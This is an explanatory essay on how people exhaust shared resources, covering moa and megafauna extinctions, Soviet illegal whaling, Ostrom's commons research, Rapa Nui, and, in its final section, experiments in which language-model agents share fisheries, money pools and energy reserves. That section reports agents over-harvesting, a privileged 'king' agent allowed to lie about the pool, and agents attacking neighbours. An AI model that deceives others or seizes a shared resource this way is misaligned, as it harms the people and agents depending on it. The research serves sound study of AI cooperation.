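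The timing of the extinctions is hard to explain by a single change in the world's climate. Most of Australia's large animals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, long before the last ice age ended, while many of those in the Americas survived until about 12,000 years ago. Earlier ice ages had begun and ended without comparable losses. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses the genomes of surviving species to estimate their past population sizes. The declines match the spread of humans better than they match changes in climate.

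Climate remains a serious possible cause of extinctions in some regions. In South America, many large mammals disappeared between about 12,900 and 11,700 years ago, when people were present and the climate was changing abruptly. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* calls the evidence inconclusive, since people might have hunted healthy populations to extinction or finished off declining ones. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* cites evidence that environmental change made some species more vulnerable.

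Direct evidence of hunting can also be scarce. Researchers once took a cut on the leg bone of an extinct Australian kangaroo as a sign of butchery. In 2025, *Australia's First Peoples* concluded that someone cut the bone after it had dried out or, more likely, fossilized, perhaps while collecting fossils. This removes a piece of evidence for hunting, but it isn't evidence that hunting didn't happen.

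I put most weight on the timing and the size bias, which make a large human role likely worldwide, even if climate mattered more in some places.

In *Destructive by nature*, Cardini (2025) asks whether such a long history of human impact means we are inevitably destructive. He notes that people often use the extinctions to argue that everyone, rich or poor, shares responsibility for today's environmental crisis. The extinctions show that people could cause great damage without capitalism. But intelligent hunters don't always exterminate their largest prey. Elephants and rhinoceroses still live in Africa and southern Asia, where people have hunted for tens of thousands of years.

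### How 2,000 people exterminated the moa

New Zealand is the best-dated case because people arrived there recently. Its moa were flightless birds, and the largest weighed more than 200 kilograms. According to Archaeology's *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand's Moa* (2014), eggshells from settlements on the South Island show that people began hunting moa after a volcanic eruption in about 1314. Bones from other sites show that the birds had disappeared from the island's lowlands by 1400 and were probably extinct by 1425.

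*An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (Holdaway and colleagues, 2014) uses these dates and genetic evidence about the first settlers to estimate that New Zealand had no more than 2,000 people, or about one per 100 square kilometres, before moa disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. VOA gives a maximum of 2,500.

So few people could do this because, as Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa* explains, moa lived a long time, had few young and had never met such an efficient predator. For example, suppose there are 100,000 birds and their numbers can grow by 5 percent a year. If 500 people each eat ten birds a year, they take 5,000, exactly as many as the birds can replace. If there are 600 people, they take 6,000. With *N* birds at the start of a year, the number at the end is

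1.05*N* − 6,000,

which reaches zero in the 37th year. Real hunters would catch fewer birds as they became harder to find, so the end would take longer. But a group only slightly larger than the sustainable number can cause an extinction within a human lifetime, and nobody in the first few years would have seen much change.

The settlers also burned forests where moa lived. *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* links the loss of easily hunted animals to later changes in Māori society, including more warfare and the building of fortified villages. The hunters' descendants suffered for the damage, but the hunters had little reason to hold back, since a family that spared a bird might lose it to the next family. *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* uses traditional sayings that still recall the losses to study how Māori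 communities responded, including the conservation rules they developed.

### What the Soviet fleets caught

The moa hunters had neither markets in the modern sense nor planners. The Soviet state planned its whaling industry. It owned the ships, set the targets and employed scientists to estimate how many whales were left.

In 1946, the Soviet Union signed an international agreement to conserve whales. The agreement led to the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which set catch limits and banned killing some species, mothers with calves, and whales below a certain length. From 1948, Soviet fleets secretly broke these rules for about three decades. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham compared the official figures with secret reports and records that Soviet scientists had saved.

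| Whales killed by Soviet fleets | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue and pygmy blue, Antarctic | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species, Antarctic | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| Right, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
| All species, North Pacific | 169,615 | 194,177 |

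In total, the fleets killed nearly 180,000 more whales than they reported. However, they reported more fin whales than they killed, because fin whales were usually legal to catch and officials could use the extra ones to account for oil and meat from protected species.

In the two Antarctic seasons from 1959 to 1961, Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks. So few were left that whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close. Earlier whalers had already made right whales rare in the eastern North Pacific, and the Soviet fleets probably killed most of those that remained. A recent estimate put the population there at about 30.

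### Why they caught so many

*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) explains how the planning system rewarded these catches. The State Planning Committee set monthly, annual and five-year targets. Workers who met a target received a 25 percent bonus, and those who exceeded it by 20 percent received a 60 percent bonus. Few fleets seem to have earned the larger bonus. Because workers earned bonuses month by month, they had no reason to slow down after a very good month.

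The main target was the total weight of whales caught, not the weight of useful products, so a rotten whale counted as much as a fresh one. The fishing ministry also ran whaling and assessed both in the same way. This made some sense for fish, since a tonne of whole fish yields nearly a tonne of product, but whaling crews threw away much of each whale.

Exceeding a target also made the next one harder to meet. In the 1961–62 season, the factory ship *Sovetskaya Rossiya* and its catcher boats had a target of 128,500 tons and caught about 141,900. The next season their target was 138,150 tons, and they caught about 154,000. If a fleet exceeded every target by 10 percent, and each year's catch became the next year's target, its catch would double in a little over seven years. No whale population could support that growth for long, though planners did lower some targets once whales became scarce.

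Crews often used only part of what they killed. Catcher boats could be 200 nautical miles from the factory ship, so many whales rotted before reaching it. On busy days, workers stripped off the blubber and threw away the rest. They sometimes measured a rotten whale and pushed it overboard whole. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* reports an estimate by Alfred Berzin, a biologist who sailed with the fleets, that Soviet whalers used barely 30 percent of their catch, compared with 90 percent for the Japanese.

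Berzin's figure looks about right against *Sovetskaya Rossiya*'s production in 1961–62. The fleet made about 27,300 tons of blubber products, 5,400 of meat, 5,500 of bone meal and 800 of liver, for a total of 39,000 tons, or 27 percent of the weight of the whales. The fleet used a somewhat larger share of each whale than this, because bone loses water when it is made into meal.

### What the planners knew

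The Soviet Union destroyed these whale populations knowingly. Scientists on the ships repeatedly warned that too few whales were left, and the government filed their reports as secret. When a scientist told the fisheries minister, Aleksandr Ishkov, that their grandchildren might live in a world without whales, Ishkov replied, according to Pacific Standard, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job."

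Each fleet also carried an inspector to enforce the international rules, but the inspectors worked for the same ministry as the whalers and received the same bonuses. In 1966, 73 percent of the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet's kills broke the rules, and the fleet still missed its target. The next year, after a poor August, the fleet found a group of protected right whales off Sakhalin and killed all of them in about a week, which helped it exceed its September target by 69 percent.

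The penalties were too small to change this. In 1968, inspectors on another fleet recorded 869 illegal catches and fined 21 people a total of 1,540 roubles, about 73 each. The average salary on one fleet was about 3,600 roubles a year, so a 25 percent bonus could be worth up to 900. A whaler who cared only about money would have done better to break the rules and pay the fine.

Foreign observers joined the fleets in 1972, which ended most of the large illegal catches. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet whalers still killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year. Catcher crews radioed ahead so that someone on the factory ship could distract the observer for the half hour it took to cut up a whale.

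### Whether capitalism was to blame

Soviet whaling is hard to explain by the pursuit of profit. By one estimate from the time, it cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much to produce whale oil as to buy it. Ivashchenko and Clapham reject the comparison because it relied on the false catch figures and on prices from other countries, and they think the new fleets may have been profitable at first. But the fleets didn't need to make a profit to stay in business, and crews received bonuses for the weight of their catch whether or not anyone wanted the whales.

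Berzin, in *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, went further and concluded that capitalism treated natural resources more reasonably than Soviet planning did. This is partly true. A private company would have had little reason to tow home a rotten whale, because it couldn't sell the carcass. As whales became scarce in the 1960s, British and Dutch owners sold their fleets, while the Soviet Union had recently built several new ones.

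However, companies from capitalist countries had already done enormous damage. Inverse describes how Norwegian, British and Japanese whalers greatly reduced populations of blue, fin and humpback whales in the 1920s and 1930s. In the 1950s, the IWC set one limit for all countries combined, so each fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the others reached it. In 1958, after the commission had said that fin whales were becoming seriously depleted, the Dutch commissioner proposed a higher limit. Japanese companies also falsified some of their catches, though apparently on a much smaller scale.

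Both systems paid people to kill whales and paid almost nobody to leave them for later. The differences between them also fit the incentives view. Japanese whalers could sell the meat and used most of each whale, while Soviet whalers earned bonuses for the weight they caught and wasted most of each carcass. The two groups were similarly intelligent and hunted the same animals with similar ships, but they behaved differently because they received different rewards.

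The Soviet Union was competing with capitalist countries for whales, so someone could still blame capitalism for Soviet whaling. Officials told crews that if they spared a whale, a foreign company would kill it for profit. This may have been partly true, but it means that the cause was competition for whales that nobody owned, which involved a socialist country as well as capitalist ones.

Soviet planners depleted the Aral Sea even though they had no foreign competitors for it. In 1960 it was the world's fourth-largest lake, covering about 68,000 square kilometres, and it lay entirely within the Soviet Union. Planners diverted water from the two rivers that fed it to irrigate cotton. By the early 1980s the lake was so salty that commercial fishing had ended, and by 1990 it had lost nearly half of its area. After the Soviet Union broke up, the new countries kept irrigating their cotton, and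 by 2007 only about a tenth of the lake was left. A dam that Kazakhstan completed in 2005 has since restored some of the northern part.

### Speed and reach

Overuse requires neither high intelligence nor markets, but intelligence and technology greatly increase the damage a species can do in a short time. Cyanobacteria changed the whole planet, but took millions of years. The St Matthew reindeer overgrazed their food in only 19 years, but were confined to one island. Soviet whalers, with a few thousand people at sea, depleted whale populations in two oceans within about three decades.

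Intelligence also helps a species avoid the consequences of overuse for longer. The reindeer had nowhere to go when they ran short of food. When humpbacks became scarce in the Southern Hemisphere, Soviet fleets moved to the North Pacific and hunted sperm whales, and the state continued to pay and feed the crews. A civilisation that could travel between stars might similarly move to new planets as it depleted old ones.

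But unlike the reindeer, the whalers had scientists who could predict the collapse and explain how to prevent it. The scientists had no power over the targets, and the people who set the targets had little to gain by listening.

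## How rules change what the same people do to a shared resource

Soviet and Japanese whalers treated whales differently because they received different rewards, but they also came from different countries. To isolate the effect of rules, we need to change the rules and keep the people the same. Economists have done this in theoretical models and laboratory experiments, and governments have sometimes done it in real villages.

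### Ten herders and a pasture

The argument that people will ruin a resource they share goes back to 1832, according to Econlib, an online economics library. That year, the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked why the cattle on common pastures were so "puny and stunted". In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, part of a 1968 article, the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the money from selling it but shares the damage from overgrazing with all the other herders.

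Suppose ten herders are each thinking of adding a cow. A cow is worth 1 to its owner and does 2 of damage to the pasture, which costs each of the ten herders 0.2. One herder then faces these results:

| | No other herder adds a cow | All nine others add a cow |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't add a cow | 0 | −1.8 |
| Adds a cow | +0.8 | −1 |

Adding a cow leaves a herder 0.8 better off whatever the others do, so all ten herders add one, and each ends up with −1 instead of 0. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all".

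Now suppose the village sets a quota and charges a fine of 1 for exceeding it. Adding a cow then gives a herder −0.2 if the others hold back and −2 if they don't. Either way, the herder does better by not adding one. The herders stop adding cows, although they are as selfish and as good at arithmetic as before.

This works only if the village usually fines the right people. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom analysed a similar game with two herders, in which overgrazing gains a herder 1 and the fine is 2. Suppose the authority judges correctly 70 percent of the time, so it fines 70 percent of the guilty and 30 percent of the innocent. Overgrazing then raises a herder's chance of a fine by only 40 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.8. Because this is less than the gain of 1, the herders still ruin the pasture, and they pay fines as well. To stop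 them, the authority has to be right more than 75 percent of the time.

Many of Hardin's readers thought the only remedies were private property or government control. Ostrom pointed out that the herders could also write their own agreement and pay someone to enforce it. In the example with ten herders, the agreement would be worthwhile as long as it cost each of them less than 1. Herders who see one another's cows every day may also make fewer mistakes than a distant official.

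### Villages that made their own rules

Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, has shared its high pastures and forests for centuries. In 1483, residents set up an association to regulate them. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. The village official who enforced it could keep half the fines. Cheating was hard to hide because someone counted the cows each summer to work out how much cheese each family would get.

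The villagers cut timber only from trees that a forester has marked. They stack the logs in roughly equal piles and draw lots for them, so nobody gains by making one pile better than the rest. The land has stayed productive, though the rules may not be the only reason. Until the nineteenth century, late marriage and emigration also limited the number of people who depended on the land.

In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about 100 fishers were fighting over the best fishing spots in the early 1970s. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a solution. Each September the fishers draw lots for the spots on a list, which are far enough apart that one net doesn't block the fish from another. Every day until January each fisher moves one spot east, and after that they move west. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will be there early and notice any intruder.

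This arrangement shares the catch fairly and has ended most of the fighting, but it doesn't limit how many people can fish, so the catch could still grow too large to last. Ostrom called it fragile because an influx of new boats could overwhelm it.

Ostrom identified eight features, which she called design principles, that the longest-lasting arrangements had in common:

- The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
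- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The people who monitor the resource are users or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets users organise themselves.
- In large systems, local groups belong to wider ones.

None of the failed cases Ostrom studied had more than three of these features. She drew up the list from the successes, so it was bound to fit them, but other researchers have since tested it on new cases. In 2009, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies and found that about two-thirds supported it.

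### When the rules failed

Bodrum, about 400 kilometres west of Alanya, had a successful inshore fishery until the 1970s. Then the government encouraged some fishers to build trawlers and rarely enforced its ban on trawling within three miles of the shore. The first trawlers' profits attracted more boats, until the fleet as a whole was spending more than it earned. By 1983 about 400 fishers were competing for roughly the same total catch, and the cooperative that had tried to settle their disputes no longer existed.

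In Mawelle, a village in Sri Lanka, fishers took turns using huge nets from the beach. They followed the order, but they couldn't keep out new nets. A law had limited the number of nets to the 32 in use in 1933. Better roads and an ice factory then made fish much more valuable, and officials let the number grow to 71 by 1945. In the 1960s, two local leaders with friends in politics added 24 more, bringing the total to 108.

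The other owners knew what this would do to their incomes, and for a while they kept the new nets out by restarting the rotation early. The new nets began at number 85, so after net 83 had its turn, the owners skipped 84 and started again with net 1. When they tried this again in 1966, the two sides fought at sea. Police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. The fishers were clever enough to see the problem and invent a way around it, but they didn't have the authority to enforce a limit.

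Nepal comes closer to an experiment, because the government changed the rules for people who stayed where they were. In 1957 it nationalised forests that many villages had managed themselves. Ostrom cites a report that villagers then began overusing the forests on a large scale, because they felt they had lost control of them and distrusted the government. In 1978 the government began returning forests to the villages, with encouraging results. Population growth may have caused some of the earlier damage, but it can't explain the improvement after 1978, because the population was still growing.

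### The same people in a laboratory

Ostrom chose most of her successful cases because they had lasted, and the youngest was more than 100 years old. Villages that ruined their pastures may have left no records. The successful cases show that people can avoid Hardin's tragedy, but not how often they do.

Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) describes a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, in which farmers with canals of mud, rock and sticks got better harvests than farmers on government systems built of concrete and iron. But the study included only systems that had lasted long enough to be studied, so it leaves out any that failed earlier.

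Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers can count every group, including the failures. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people could protect a shared resource by making agreements, punishing one another, or both.

In this series of experiments, eight people received tokens in each round. They could put a token into a safe investment that paid 5 cents, or into a shared resource. If the group put *X* tokens into the resource, it paid out

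23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents,

divided in proportion to the tokens each person had put in. The group earned most with 36 tokens in the resource, when each token paid 14 cents. But anyone who then added another token would earn 13.75 cents on it instead of 5, while everyone else's tokens paid slightly less. Selfish players who calculate correctly will keep adding tokens until there are 64, when each pays only 7 cents. The group then gets

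(7 − 5) × 64 / [(14 − 5) × 36] ≈ 40 percent

of the possible gain from using the resource.

When players had 10 tokens each and could not talk, they achieved 37 percent, close to this prediction. With 25 tokens each, they achieved −3 percent, slightly worse than if they had ignored the resource. The researchers then gave groups with 25 tokens per person various ways to restrain themselves.

| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | Share after paying for fines |
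|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine one another | −3% | −3% |
| Fine one another without talking | 39% | Improvement wiped out |
| Talk before each round | 62% | 62% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on their own limits and fines | 93% | About 90% |

Most people kept their promises, even though standard game theory predicts that talk will make no difference when nobody has to keep a promise. The players who could talk before each round saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had cheated, but a complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to get the cheat to keep to the agreement again.

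The last row of the table may overstate the benefit of self-made rules. Six groups could write their own rules, and the 93 percent is the average for the four that did. The two that declined achieved 56 percent. Groups that can agree on rules may also be better at cooperating in general, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the rules.

Letting people fine one another may matter less than letting them talk. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found that letting players punish one another didn't increase cooperation, whether or not they could also make agreements. Agreements worked significantly better. Inequality makes agreement harder, though. In *Covenants before the swords*, an experiment with unequal groups, most groups that could talk reached an agreement, but they usually chose one that seemed fair over one that would have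 earned the most. Groups that could punish before they could talk were less likely to agree later.

Juan Camilo Cárdenas and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2000 with Colombian villagers who depended on local forests. In five places, villagers could talk to one another. In five others, the researchers imposed the ideal limit and a fine for exceeding it, but each person had only a one in 16 chance of being inspected. Villagers under the imposed limit took more than those who could talk, which suggests that a weakly enforced outside rule can restrain people less than talking to one another does.

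### Whether restraint is only weakness

People with stone axes or small herds may seem restrained because they can't do much damage. The experiments tested a version of this objection by giving some players 25 tokens instead of 10, and those players overused the resource more. Even when players could talk, those with 25 tokens broke their agreements 13 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those with 10. But players with 25 tokens still did far better with an agreement than without one.

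Real islands are a harder test because their inhabitants couldn't easily leave. Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is the most famous case. In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that its people cut down their forest, partly to move their giant statues, and that hunger and war followed. In his account, the population, once perhaps 15,000 or more, had already fallen steeply when the first Europeans arrived in 1722.

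The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo dispute nearly every step of Diamond's account. They date the first settlement to about 1200, several centuries later than he did, and think the population never rose much above 3,000. They blame much of the forest's disappearance on rats, which arrived with the settlers and ate the palms' seeds. They also showed that a small team with ropes could "walk" an upright statue without logs. In their view, the real collapse came after European contact. Slave raiders from Peru took about 1,500 people in 1862 and 1863, disease killed many more, and by 1877 only 111 people were left.

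Genetic evidence supports Hunt and Lipo's account of the population. In 2024, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues studied the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. After a population crash, people are more closely related and inherit more long stretches of identical DNA. The genomes showed no sign of a severe crash in the 1600s and were consistent with steady population growth until the 1860s. The analysis might miss a small or brief decline, but it should have detected the disaster Diamond described.

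The people of Rapa Nui lost their forest and all their native land birds. It is uncertain how much of this rats caused, since Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork found tooth marks on only a minority of old palm nuts, and plenty of evidence of cutting and burning. The island is good evidence that a small society without markets could do lasting ecological damage, but it does little to show that such damage must destroy the society responsible, because the islanders adapted by growing crops in gardens covered with stones to keep the soil moist.

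Tikopia, in the Solomon Islands, had nearly 1,300 people on less than five square kilometres when the anthropologist Raymond Firth visited in 1928 and 1929. That is more than 250 people per square kilometre, so low population density can't explain its survival. The first settlers had burned forest and killed off several kinds of birds. Over many centuries, their descendants replaced the forest with orchards of useful trees. In about 1600, according to the islanders' traditions, they killed all their pigs, which damaged gardens and ate food that people could have eaten.

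Firth found that Tikopians also deliberately limited their population. They practised contraception, many younger sons stayed unmarried, and some parents killed newborn babies. According to tradition, the islanders also killed two groups or drove them out to sea in struggles over land. Tikopia shows that people can live within limits for centuries, but their restraint harmed the pigs, the babies and the losing groups, who were weaker than the rest of the islanders.

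Comparing Tikopia with Rapa Nui doesn't isolate the effect of rules, because their environments differ too. Diamond and the archaeologist Barry Rolett compared 69 Pacific islands in 2004 and found that forests were more likely to disappear on dry, cool islands, where trees grow back slowly. Rapa Nui is drier and cooler than Tikopia, so the same behaviour would have done more damage there.

### Indigenous lands

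Present-day evidence covers much larger areas. Stephen Garnett and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Indigenous peoples manage or have rights to at least 38 million square kilometres, more than a quarter of the world's land. In 2024, Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues, including several Indigenous researchers, searched hundreds of publications and found no study supporting the popular claim that this land contains 80 percent of the world's biodiversity. They warned that repeating the claim could discredit the sound evidence that Indigenous peoples protect nature.

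Some of that evidence comes from satellites. Jocelyne Sze and colleagues reported in 2022 that Indigenous lands in the tropics had about a fifth less deforestation than unprotected land. Much Indigenous land is far from roads and cities, so loggers might have left it alone anyway. To account for this, the researchers compared it with land that was similarly remote and suitable for farming. But they measured only the loss of trees, which doesn't show whether hunters have emptied a forest of large animals.

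In a 2019 study, Richard Schuster and colleagues found slightly more vertebrate species on Indigenous-managed land than in protected areas in Australia, Brazil and Canada. They used maps of where each species is thought to live, so they couldn't tell how many animals were left.

Changes in land rights make it easier to separate the effect of rules from that of culture or remoteness. Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi (2020) compared forest just inside and just outside the borders of Indigenous territories in the Brazilian Amazon. Deforestation was significantly lower inside territories that had full legal title, but not inside those still waiting for it. Gaining title increased residents' power to keep out loggers and ranchers, but presumably didn't immediately change their values.

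However, in an earlier study, also of the Brazilian Amazon, Ariel BenYishay and colleagues (2017) found no effect on deforestation when communities gained formal rights. Both results may be right, since a title makes little difference where nobody is trying to clear the land or where the police won't enforce it. There is fairly strong evidence that Indigenous lands keep more of their forest, but it is less certain how much of this is due to legal rights.

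### From a village to a planet

Protecting a shared resource may be much harder for billions of people, or for the colonies of an interstellar civilisation, than for villagers in Törbel, who can recognise one another's cows. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, a survey of this research, lists the effects of group size and of differences between users as the two main unsolved theoretical puzzles.

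The temptation to cheat hardly depends on the size of the group. In the example with ten herders, adding a cow gains its owner 0.8. With 1,000 herders, the owner's share of the damage is only 0.002, so the gain rises to 0.998. A fine of 1 would still outweigh it. But in a larger group, it is harder to agree on the quota and to catch the people who exceed it.

Water users in several small groundwater basins near Los Angeles agreed to limit their pumping. In neighbouring San Bernardino County, an agency sought a single settlement for a huge area with fifteen basins. People disagreed about where water was short and whose rights came first, and the agency gave up its court case in 1974. Ostrom thought the agency might have done better to let each area solve its own problems within a larger system.

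At least one agreement has worked worldwide. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Conditions were unusually good because a few companies made most of the chemicals and soon found substitutes. Governments have had far less success limiting carbon dioxide, which nearly everyone emits.

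All the parties to the Montreal Protocol can also contact one another within a second, whereas colonies around different stars would wait years for a reply. Sandberg's warning about agreements between parties who have lost contact would apply to many of those colonies.

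## Experiments with AI agents that share a resource

The villagers and volunteers who learned to protect a shared resource were all human, so we can't infer from their behaviour how a different kind of mind would respond to the same rules. AI agents are the only non-human minds whose ability and incentives researchers can both vary. Researchers can put a more capable system in the same situation, or give the same system a new rule, and rerun the game dozens of times. The agents in these experiments are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can reason, talk and choose actions in words.

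### A lake that doubles every month

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation that many later studies have copied or adapted. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish double by the next month, so if the lake starts with *S* tons and the agents catch *H* in total, the next month starts with

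min[100, 2(*S* − *H*)].

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish die out. A run lasts at most 12 months.

The agents can catch 10 tons each every month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If they catch 12 tons each, the stock falls to 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when they empty the lake. Even a selfish agent should want to avoid this, because it would get 120 tons in a year if everyone caught 10 tons a month, but only 20 if the group caught and divided all the fish in the first month.

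Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the fishery and on two mathematically equivalent games, one about a pasture and the other about a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Most of the other models never sustained it for the full year, and some always ruined it in the first month.

These failures look more like poor foresight than greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch without a group to consult, even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Models that better predicted how much the group could safely take also sustained the resource for longer. The resource lasted an average of four months longer when agents were reminded that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount.

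Social conditions also affected the outcome. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22 percent more than agents that could. When a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent. The more capable models generally depleted the resource less, the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence by itself made agents destructive.

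### Giving one agent more power

In GovSim, all the agents have the same rights. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent an advantage. Four copies of the same model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to the original $120.

In the equal version, all four agents chose at once and could take up to $30 each. In the other versions, three agents chose first and the fourth could see how much they had taken. If the fourth agent was a "boss", it could take up to $30, while a "king" could take everything that was left. In the last version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool survived all 12 rounds, with five runs in each case.

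| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seizing the pool was a bad plan even for a selfish king. In each round, an agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the whole group left. If all four took $15, the king earned

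15/3 + 60/4 = 20,

or 240 over 12 rounds. If the king instead took all $75 that the others had left in the first round, it earned 25 and the game was over. A clever selfish king would wait until the last round to take everything, and in the runs that lasted, the GPT-4o and o3 kings did something close to this.

Most of the other kings didn't wait, although the models seemed able to work out that they should. In a separate test, all six models chose a sustainable strategy over immediate gain at least 92 percent of the time. The distribution of power therefore affected the outcome more than the models' ability to reason about the game.

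The presence of a king also changed how the weaker agents behaved. When all the agents were equal, GPT-5 agents took more than their fair share of the sustainable catch in 8 percent of their turns. Under a king, the three weaker GPT-5 agents did so in 64 percent, and in their written reasoning they often treated restraint as futile when the king had no limit. The newer GPT-5 did worse under a king than the older GPT-4o.

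When people played a one-round version of this game, the 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round of the AI games, GPT-4o kings took $17.40, GPT-5 kings $25.80 and GPT-4o mini kings $72.60. The AI kings had more reason to hold back because, unlike the human kings, they had later rounds to protect.

### Larger groups, worse neighbours

The number of agents can matter as much as their power. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and turn them into short programs. Half the instructions asked for selfish strategies and half for ones that served the group.

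They then simulated 512 users, each with one AI assistant. The assistants played in groups without talking or knowing who the others were. After each set of games, users tended to copy the model and instruction of someone who had earned more. Total earnings in the shared-resource game were scored from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (the best possible). The population eventually scored 91 when assistants played in groups of four and 15 in groups of 64.

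Willis and colleagues think cooperation survives in small groups because some of these groups consist entirely of cooperators, who earn so much that others copy them. If half of the population cooperates, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only cooperators, while a group of 64 has a chance of about 1 in 18 billion billion. Selfish instructions spread faster in the large groups, even though the AI models were no more capable there than in the small ones. Greedy colonists take over the frontier in Hanson's model in a similar way. The three AI models are of similar age, so this result doesn't show whether newer ones would deplete the resource more.

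A description of the other agents can also change how much a group takes. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran the GovSim fishery with four models and told the agents they were on either good or bad terms. With the models and rules unchanged, groups of three agents did clearly better when told they were on good terms than when told they were on bad terms in 10 of 12 comparisons. But some groups did better when the instructions didn't mention relations.

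Protecting a resource doesn't necessarily protect the weaker agents that depend on it. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) put 20 GPT-5 mini agents in a game in which they built industries and armies, attacked their neighbours and used up a shared biosphere. When agents could announce their next attack, the share of runs that ended in extinction fell from 40 to 7 percent, and more of the biosphere remained. But the average share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 percent. Communication seems to have preserved the biosphere for fewer survivors. All the agents used the same model, so the difference came from the rules.

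### What happens when there isn't enough

Agents that look restrained when a resource is plentiful may still exhaust it when it is scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had four copies of a model draw electricity from a shared reserve for 24 rounds. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3. Each agent was told to keep its own supply running and could not communicate with the others.

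The reserve refilled like a fish population. If it held *S* kilowatt-hours and had a capacity of *K*, it gained

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

each round, where *r* was its refill rate. It refilled fastest when half full, gaining *rK*/4. With a capacity of 60 and a rate of 0.733, this came to 11 kilowatt-hours, exactly what the four agents needed from it. Lowering the rate to 0.611 reduced the gain to about 9.2, so the agents then needed 20 percent more than the reserve could replace.

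All three models kept the reserve at a healthy level when it could meet the agents' demand, but 29 of the 30 groups nearly emptied it when demand was 20 percent higher. If losses and wear are ignored, each agent could have prevented this by saving about 0.46 kilowatt-hours per round, less than 5 percent of its nightly demand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the agents with two calculated benchmarks. In one, a planner chose a single policy for all four users and took everyone's electricity supply into account. In the other, which represented open access, each user considered only its own supply. Both benchmarks gave less weight to electricity in later rounds.

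If each round counted 95 percent as much as the one before, the planner and the selfish users would both preserve the reserve. At 90 percent, the selfish users would drain it about as badly as the AI agents did. At these rates, electricity ten rounds away counts about 60 and 35 percent as much as electricity now. Selfishness alone was therefore not enough to empty the reserve in this model, because patient selfish users would save it. The AI agents may have been impatient, planned badly or failed to coordinate, but the experiment can't show which.

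Better foresight would help a selfish agent protect a resource it expects to need again, but would give it no such reason to spare a living planet it could use once and leave.

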